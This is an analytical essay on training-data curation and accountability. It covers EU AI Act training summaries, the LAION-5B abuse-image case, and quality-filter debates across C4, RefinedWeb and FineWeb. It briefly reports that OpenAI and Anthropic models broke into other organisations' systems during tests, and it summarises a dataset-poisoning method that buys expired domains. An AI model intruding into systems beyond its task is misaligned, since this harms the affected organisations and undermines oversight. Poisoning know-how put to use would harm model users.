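The lab's low grades for frontier developers therefore mostly reflect other omissions. As of August, it had found no company that listed the websites it had scraped, although the template plainly requires the most important ones. Most companies named Common Crawl without specifying which batches they had used. Many described what they "may" do to illegal content, so readers can't tell whether they did it. These are serious failings for rights-holders, but a company could fix all of them and get top grades without explaining what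 its quality filter favours.

### What companies wrote about their filters

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes the uncontroversial sentence that the company's smaller public datasets undergo preprocessing "such as quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering". The sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and in the summary for GPT-5.2.

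Other details changed between the three models. OpenAI put GPT-5.2's successors in a higher size range for video, updated the list of models that generated synthetic text, and gave a crawling period for GPT-6 Astra that begins in 2013 instead of 2018. It seems much more likely that the sentence is too general to reflect changes in the filters than that the filters stayed the same, since the best cut-off varies with a model's size.

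OpenAI did not use the field that comes closest to selection. It names Common Crawl as its only large public dataset but describes no method for choosing parts of it. Its sentence about quality filtering is in the next field, which is for smaller datasets. A reader would probably assume that OpenAI filters Common Crawl in a similar way. Its description of the text as a whole includes the phrase "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but it doesn't explain what "curated" or "filtered" means.

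The summaries do contain one specific criterion. OpenAI uses a US government list of markets known for piracy as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. Anyone can look up that list and dispute what is on it. If a company can disclose this list, it could presumably also name the texts it uses to recognise good writing, though that information would be more valuable to its competitors.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, doesn't mention quality filtering. Anthropic writes that it removes illegal content by "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", but doesn't explain what the scores measure. The only value choice it presents as deliberate is the inclusion of sources in a diverse range of languages, with Basque and Breton among the smaller ones.

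In another answer, Anthropic writes that a portion of the corpus "comes from acquired physical texts". Somebody had to choose which books or papers to acquire, and readers might care more about that choice, since books are an obvious place to look for exemplary writing. The summary doesn't give the number of texts, their subjects or how they were chosen. The template requires only a narrative description of such sources, and a single sentence arguably meets that requirement.

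Google describes its filters slightly more fully. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, gives the aim of quality filtering as "to mitigate risks and improve training data reliability". Reliability is at least a recognisable goal, but readers would need to know how Google measures it, since the copy of GPT-3's filter showed that a quality score does not necessarily reflect reliability.

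The law did not make Google disclose anything new about filtering. The sentence on quality filtering in Google's legally required summary also appears in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. If anything, the summary is vaguer. According to the model card, data preparation "involves, on a case-by-case basis" filtering irrelevant or harmful material, including pornographic and violent content, but in the summary it only "may also involve" this.

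By contrast, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names and links the main datasets used for Apertus 1.5, explains what each contributes and states that the developers emphasised law, medicine and science. One of the datasets is a selection of educational text from the DataComp-LM corpus, so readers can partly trace how the developers defined good text, as they can with IBM.

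They also describe a classifier for removing toxic documents, name the language model it builds on and link to the data that trained it. Toxic text is usually legal, so removing it is a value choice. They say most of their datasets went through further quality classifiers, which they make available. All this is in their answer on illegal content, where the template doesn't call for selection practices, so a strict grader could deduct points for some of the most informative sentences in the document.

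Some parts of the summary are weaker than others. It has "yes" ticked for using crawlers and for generating synthetic text but gives no details of either. The code for preparing version 1.5's text had not yet been released, although the code for version 1 was public and the summary describes the filtering as very similar.

The next table compares these summaries with the six items of a full record, using the same lenient standard as the earlier table of companies' answers. Details in linked documents also count, but rules that exist only to comply with the law do not.

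| Company and models | Most specific detail about selection | Items covered at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Aims for broad coverage of topics, places, languages and formats | 1: reason |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Deliberately includes smaller languages | 1: reason |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Filters for "reliability" | 1: reason |
| Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 | Names a toxicity classifier and its training data | 4: reason, reference examples, scoring method, threshold |

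Apertus gets credit for its threshold only because code that reproduces a filter has to contain one, and a reader would have to search the code to find it. None of the companies recorded who made the decisions or measured whose writing they excluded. The single point for each frontier developer is generous, since nearly every curator aims for broad coverage and reliability. A critic would find no basis in any of the three for challenging the choice between the aunt's letter and the teacher's.

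### Enforcement so far

The AI Office can now demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations of a model, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A few days before these powers took effect, a Commission official said that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

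The EU's AI Office first formally used its investigatory powers under the AI Act on 29 August 2026, when it sent out two sets of requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as about safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. The Office told them to provide the summaries and explain how they respect copyright. It can fine companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

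By October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The report says the replies concerned safety and security, which conflicts with Mondaq's account. Mondaq distinguishes the two sets of requests and is probably right about which set went to the larger group. The Commission has not named the companies, and receiving a request does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the law.

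Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting in December 2026, over incidents in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. These investigations would be the most serious action now in prospect, but they are unrelated to training summaries. The Commission says it has so far only requested information about the incidents and is assessing the replies.

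Members of the public can't use the AI Office's complaints tool to report a poor training summary. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, and employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously. An author who can't find her website in a summary would need another route, such as a copyright claim.

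The known formal requests about training summaries have gone to companies that published too little to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have at least published something, but the AI Office could still press them for the missing domain names, because the template clearly requires those. It would have a weaker basis for asking what "quality" means, since the only relevant field covers a general approach to choosing parts of large public datasets.

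The Commission can revise the template in light of experience. The Dublin team suggests six improvements in *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), including more structured questions, better guidance and a central website for all the summaries, but none would add a field for selection criteria. In such a field, companies could give the reason for each major filter and the share of text it removed without publishing a classifier. But companies already leave out domain names that the template requires, so unless the AI Office insists on proper answers, they might well fill in the new field with another general statement about quality and safety.

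## Whether disclosure lets anyone hold curators to account

If the European template added a field for selection criteria and every company filled it in honestly, the woman whose father is going blind could find out why her chatbot's answer matches her aunt's view, but she still might not be able to do anything about it.

### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation and a defence of what it did. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, which may bring consequences for the actor. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or even a single journalist. Applied to training data, the definition gives a chain of four links:

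1. The curator gives an account of the selection.
2. A forum can check whether the account is true.
3. The forum can question the curator and judge the answers.
4. Consequences can follow.

Bovens treats checking as part of questioning. Here it needs to be a separate step because hardly anyone outside a company can see its training data.

A datasheet supplies only part of the first link. In Bovens's definition, the actor must feel obliged to come forward and address a specific forum, whereas curators mostly write datasheets voluntarily, for whoever happens to read them. He regards open information as a very important prerequisite for accountability, but not as accountability itself, because making information open doesn't guarantee that anyone in particular will scrutinise it.

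The fourth link requires only that consequences be possible. They can be as informal as bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish an agency, but they can expose its mistakes to a parliament that can.

### Illegal images in an open dataset

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of 5.8 billion links to web images, each with a caption, for training models that work with pictures. The datasheet in *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the collection, describes the selection better than most datasheets do. LAION started with more than 50 billion images in Common Crawl and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matched its image. It kept English pairs that scored above 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. It named its sponsors, Hugging Face and Stability AI,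 and acknowledged that the collection contained sexually explicit, racist and abusive material.

LAION also warned that using the dataset as it stood for production models would be "neither safe nor responsible". The warning had little effect. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on LAION-5B, according to 404 Media, and Stability AI, one of the two sponsors named in the datasheet, helped to fund the generator.

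In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that someone had brought the observatory suspicious examples after failing to get anyone else to act. None of the examples matched known abuse images, but they led him to search more systematically.

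Thiel submitted links from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He began with the links that LAION's own classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. LAION had published the classifier's score for every link, which Thiel said had definitely helped. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then examined the matches. Reading through the dataset would not have worked, because the law forbids people to go looking for such images, and a random sample of 100,000 links would have had less than a 2% chance of containing even one of the 1,008 live links Thiel identified.

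LAION withdrew the dataset at once. Eight months later, it announced a repaired version (LAION, 2024). It had compared the original with 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations and with others from Thiel, and had removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead.

All four links of the chain were present. LAION had given an account, an expert could check the data, the press and child-protection groups could judge the result, and the law made consequences possible. That possibility was enough, even though Thiel thought nobody was quite sure what the law required of someone who held a thousand illegal images among billions of others.

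Thiel told Hendrix that he could do the analysis only because the developers had been open about their training material. But the published links and scores mattered much more than the datasheet's written answers, one of which records that NeurIPS ethics reviewers had found no serious ethical issues. Even with open data, about 21 months passed before anyone with the right tools and enough standing intervened. Developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). They had the same data as Thiel but nobody to report to who would act on their findings.

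The consequences barely affected the models. Deleting a link does not change a model that has already learned from the image, and Thiel estimated that thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. At the end of December 2023, he knew of none that had been withdrawn. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, a partner of Stability AI, later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the findings were the reason.

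Copies of the dataset were another problem. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the images. LAION could only urge other people to delete their copies. Publishing a corrected list was also risky, because anyone could have found the illegal links by comparing it with the old one. LAION removed about 65 million links in total, so the illegal ones among them are hard to pick out.

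This was an unusually easy case to judge. Nobody defended the images, the law already prohibited them, and experts had spent years building databases for recognising them. No comparable database exists for checking whether a filter wrongly rejected good writing, such as a wise letter. LAION also never had to defend a value choice, such as using an OpenAI model to determine which captions suited which pictures.

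### How benchmarks outweighed a bias finding

Researchers have also acted as a forum for challenging choices that broke no law. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list deleted a lot of African American English. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* later cited their audit as a reason for its principle of "neutral filtering", which meant using no machine-learned filter except one for identifying languages, to avoid introducing more bias.

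The C4 audit had found bias in a word list, which is about as simple as a filter can be, so it was an odd reason for the RefinedWeb team to prefer simple rules to learned ones. Readers can find this gap in the team's reasoning because both papers are public. Its own rules were not obviously neutral either. The team blocked 4.6 million web domains and scored web addresses using a list of words it had weighted by severity. Its filtering rules then discarded about half of the documents that had passed the language check. To its credit, the team also examined commonly used blocklists and found that they wrongly included popular blogging platforms.

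In early 2024, the curators of *Dolma* followed the RefinedWeb team's example and wrote that quality filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". Yet they used trained classifiers to remove toxic text, though they acknowledged in the same paper that existing detection methods had discriminated against minority groups. They found that a strict toxicity threshold, which removed about 30% of the text, produced better models than a lenient one that removed about 6%, but they chose the lenient one because they needed the tokens.

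Later that year, opinion among open developers shifted toward learned filters. Guilherme Penedo, first author of the RefinedWeb paper, was also first author of *The FineWeb Datasets*, which used a classifier to select its educational subset. The *DataComp-LM* team compared four open corpora, found that RefinedWeb gave the best results, adopted its rules and added a learned quality filter, which the team called "key" to a good training set. Changing only the details of that filter could move a test model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 35% to 44%.

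After building Dolma, the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models on text selected by the DataComp-LM classifier. The institute's later Olmo 3 models and the model in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* also relied on learned quality filters.

The FineWeb team published some evidence for the earlier worry about bias, which none of these results refuted. In the team's tests on text from various sources, the model trained on plain FineWeb was better than the one trained on the educational subset at predicting tweets in African American English and posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites with a reputation for extremism. The educational filter made the model worse at both, though many readers would regret the first loss and welcome the second. The team released both datasets, so other developers could at least choose between them.

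Disclosure let these teams copy each other's methods and compare results within months, which improved open models quickly. The teams were a real forum, able to check and criticise each other's work, but they judged it mainly by benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A corpus can lose much of a dialect without lowering a model's scores on those benchmarks. Trading dialect coverage for higher scores may well have been worthwhile, since a model that knows very little is no use to speakers of any dialect, but nobody had to justify that choice to the people whose writing was removed.

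Harsh filters don't always produce the best benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeating the best text more often consistently beat a flat quality cut-off, and their method can keep pages that a cut-off would remove. The writers of those pages benefited by luck, as they had no more say in this decision than in the earlier ones.

These corpora also illustrate what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it. C4's makers wrote a rule that deletes lines without closing punctuation. Dolma's curators dropped C4's other rules but kept that one, applied to paragraphs, because it did well in their tests. FineWeb's curators found that it would remove about 30% of their tokens and replaced it with a milder version. A poet whose verse was filtered out would struggle to work out whom to ask.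 One of Bovens's solutions is to hold the whole organisation responsible, which for training data would make the company that trains a model answerable for every rule it inherited.

### Checking an account without the data

Anyone can download FineWeb and check a claim about it, but readers can't tell whether an account of a secret corpus is true. If only 10% of the invented company's family letters advise leaving home, the company could write 30% in its datasheet and no reader would notice. Testing the chatbot would not show which figure was right, because post-training also affects its advice.

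Some developers make their training corpus searchable. The search system Infini-gram can count how often any string of words appears in trillions of tokens. The Allen Institute for AI used it to build OLMoTrace (2025), which takes an answer from one of its models and shows where the same wording appears in the training data. A user who received bad advice could look for its likely sources within seconds.

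A match doesn't prove that the model got the idea from that document, and a search can't find letters that gave the same advice in other words. If the teacher's letter doesn't appear, the search can't show whether the company rejected it, removed it as a duplicate or never had it. To distinguish these cases, people would need to search the pool as well as the selection.

When a corpus is secret, outsiders can try membership tests, which use a model's behaviour to guess whether it trained on a particular text. Most rely on models' tendency to assign higher probability to text they trained on. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 of these tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. They compared texts from the training data with texts outside it that matched them as closely as possible in vocabulary and, where they could, in date and quality.

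The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, which means they scored a text from the training data higher than one from outside it 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best test that needs no labelled examples reached only 0.59 on pretraining text.

For ordinary web pages, Shi and colleagues used pages that fell just above and just below the quality filter's threshold, so the tests had to identify which borderline pages the filter had let in. An outsider trying to work out whether the invented company had accepted a particular letter would face much the same task. Suppose the outsider's test has an AUC of 0.68, and its scores for accepted and rejected texts follow bell curves of equal width. If the outsider sets it to wrongly flag 10% of the rejected texts, it will catch about 27% of the accepted ones. The company kept only about 4% of the 1.2 million texts it rated, so about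 nine in ten of the flagged texts will be ones it rejected.

An outsider might compare the average score of many letters that advise leaving home with that of many letters that advise staying, since averaging would reduce random error. But when Shi and colleagues let their two groups of texts differ in other ways, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42. If letters advising people to leave are blunter, the bluntness might affect their scores. The tests also need the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

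Giving auditors confidential access would be far more reliable. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, including information about its training data. An auditor could run a filter on a random sample of the unfiltered text to check whether the company had described its selection criterion correctly. The auditor could then publish the filter's effects without releasing the text or the filter.

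The company would have to keep its rejected text, and the auditor would need some assurance that nobody had altered the files, which fingerprints could provide. LAION computed a fingerprint for every image in early 2023 to guard against tampering, and a year later it used the fingerprints to find the illegal images. If a developer gave an auditor the fingerprints of its training files on the day training began, the auditor could detect any later substitution.

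The public would still have to trust the auditor, whom the company usually pays. IBM let an outside firm examine its data, which shows that such access is practical, at least for a company that wants to reassure its customers.

### What the new outside audits cover

Six large American companies have now agreed to outside audits, but for a different purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. In December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to announce how they would keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

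The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas for internal controls. Neither account mentions data selection. The controls apply during training as well as afterwards, so an auditor might ask whether a company had filtered out instructions for making a pathogen, but would have no reason to ask about letters of advice.

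Even for safety, the later steps from disclosure to accountability look weak. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called the standards "morally binding". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the accord seems to have no legal force and that the government has not given its new AI task force a role in enforcing it. The companies aim to have committees of their own boards review compliance by the end of January.

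Other outside testing has a similar focus. Reflection, which did not sign the accord, had other firms test its Beam model for cheating on tasks, hacking ability and resistance to attacks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. These tests examined the model's behavior and did not cover the choice of its training text.

### Seeing without being able to act

Some critics doubt that more disclosure would help. *Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal, one of which is that it can be disconnected from power. If people learn about a bad practice and it continues anyway, they may become more cynical. LAION's datasheet fits this description, since LAION warned plainly against commercial use but had no means of preventing it.

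That is a good argument for requiring more than disclosure, but a poor argument for secrecy. The first complaints about LAION-5B achieved nothing because the people who made them had no power to act on what they knew. A child-protection agency with that power would not have found the images without access to the dataset.

Ananny and Crawford also warn that organisations can use disclosure to conceal things, for example by releasing so much material that nobody finds the important part. A company can also use disclosure to deflect blame. In the datasheet, LAION told users to filter the data themselves and described website owners who hadn't blocked crawling as having consented to it. It conceded that the people in the photographs might not have consented. These answers were candid, but they moved much of the responsibility to other people.

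Vague statements protect curators best because nobody can show that they are false, whereas a specific warning can be used against anyone who ignores it. After LAION's warning, no company that built a product on the unfiltered dataset could plausibly claim not to have known about the risks. Requiring precise answers and penalizing false ones would therefore make it much harder for curators to use disclosure to avoid blame.

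Most people also lack the time or skill to read a datasheet. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied many kinds of compulsory disclosure in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that it works when people use the information in everyday decisions and the organisations notice and respond. Their best-known example of success is the hygiene grade in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat, understand it at a glance and can easily go elsewhere, and owners notice when they lose customers.

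A datasheet with some 50 answers does none of this for someone opening a chatbot. A grade like the ones restaurants get for hygiene wouldn't work for moral outlook either, because diners agree that a clean kitchen is better than a dirty one, while people disagree about what children owe their parents. A few pairs of letters that curators accepted and rejected, shown where people choose a chatbot, would come closer, though many people would still skip them.

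Disclosure can help hold curators to account even if not everyone reads the documents. Thiel checked LAION-5B on behalf of millions of people who had never heard of it. Journalists, researchers and business customers can do the same for selection criteria if they have enough detail and someone listens to them.

A more practical worry is that openness helps attackers. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could buy expired web domains that appear in a published list of links and put new images there. They estimated that $60 could have bought control of 0.01% of an earlier LAION dataset. In response, LAION computed its fingerprints, a further record that reduced this danger because a replaced image no longer matches its fingerprint.

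Published classifiers have no equally simple defence against pages written to pass them. Search engines have faced the same problem for decades. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has been public since 2024, and the *K2-Horizon* team still relied on it in 2026, so manipulation has evidently not made it useless, although a small amount could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Who can contest a value choice

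Even if the company's account is complete, true and easy to read, it doesn't make the company accountable unless somebody is entitled to an answer. Bovens considers legal accountability the clearest kind because courts apply detailed standards, but only some of the people who object to a developer's use of data have such a standard to invoke.

| Who objects | Basis for demanding an answer | Likely consequence |
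|---|---|---|
| An author whose book a developer copied | Copyright law | Damages or a settlement |
| A person whose private details are in the data | Data-protection law in some countries | Deletion from the dataset |
| A business that buys access to a model | Its contract | A lost sale |
| Another researcher | Professional norms, if the data are open | Criticism, or a different method next time |
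| A user who disputes the model's moral outlook | Usually none | Bad publicity or a lost subscription |

Objections can succeed without a lawsuit if people already recognise the interest behind them. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of them, but removed every link that matched as a precaution. The request was specific and easy to grant, it came from a respected organisation, and hardly anyone would dispute children's claim to privacy.

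The woman who thinks her chatbot gives too much weight to family duty has a much harder case. She has no general right to balanced advice, and removing one letter would make no difference. If she switches to a rival, she will probably know just as little about how its developer chose its text. The company may also reasonably reply that thousands of other users like the advice.

There are good reasons not to give a chatbot user a legal right to a different answer. Readers can't sue an anthology's editor for preferring stern letters to indulgent ones, and few people would want them to. A government body with the power to correct the moral outlook of training data could easily impose its own. But the comparison with an editor is limited, because readers can see what is in an anthology and buy another. A few companies supply the most widely used chatbots, which give their advice mostly in private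 and are trained on text that is mostly secret.

A forum could have power over a company's procedure without choosing its values. It could require the company to explain whose idea of good advice its guide contains, check that the explanation is true, have an auditor measure the effect, and make the company reply to serious objections, all without choosing between the aunt's idea and the teacher's. An ombudsman could do this with no power except to publish its findings. If it found that a company had promised neutral advice while filtering out nine-tenths of one side, customers and journalists could make the company face consequences.

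Professional peers, such as experienced editors and archivists, could serve as another forum, which would relieve some of the pressure that Nguyen describes. But the experience with RefinedWeb shows that peers can overlook the same problems, so they would be a poor choice as the only judges.

### Public input into selection

Another proposal is to involve the public before training begins. Bovens classes this as participation rather than accountability, because it comes before the decision and gives nobody the power to judge the result. Participation could still improve the decision, and developers have tried versions of it.

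In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. The two organisations trained a model on the resulting rules and described the work in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). The participants influenced the rules the model learned to follow, but not the choice of its pretraining text.

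BigScience, an international research collaboration, came closer to shared selection when it built ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, in 2022. Participants nominated and documented sources in languages they knew, and those sources supplied about 62% of the text. This gave speakers of many languages some influence over what the corpus contained. Most participants were researchers, though, so the curators were a much broader group than usual but did not represent the general public.

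Members of the public could also rate the texts themselves. Developers may resist this because *DataComp-LM* found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for identifying good training data. That finding depends on defining good data as text that raises benchmark scores, and a panel choosing letters of advice would have a different aim.

The way a company combines the ratings could matter more than who gives them. If 60 of 100 panel members agree with the aunt and 40 with the teacher, and each gives 9 to letters on their own side and 6 to the others, letters like the aunt's will average 7.8 and letters like the teacher's 7.2. With a cut-off of 7.5, the company would keep all of the first kind and none of the second, so the training data would contain only the majority's view even though 40% of the panel disagreed with it. Choosing letters in proportion to the panel's support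 would preserve both views, but would also admit views that most of the panel considered harmful. The company would have to choose between these methods, or ask the panel to choose, before anyone rated a letter.

The same panel could become a forum if the company invited it back after training. It could examine borderline letters, an auditor's measurements and examples of the chatbot's advice, and question the people who ran the selection. Retraining a large model to satisfy a panel would usually cost too much, and the case of LAION-5B shows how rarely consequences reach existing models. But the company could commit in advance to changing the guide for its next model if, say, two-thirds of the panel rejected its explanation. The woman could then take her complaint to the panel, though it might agree with her aunt.
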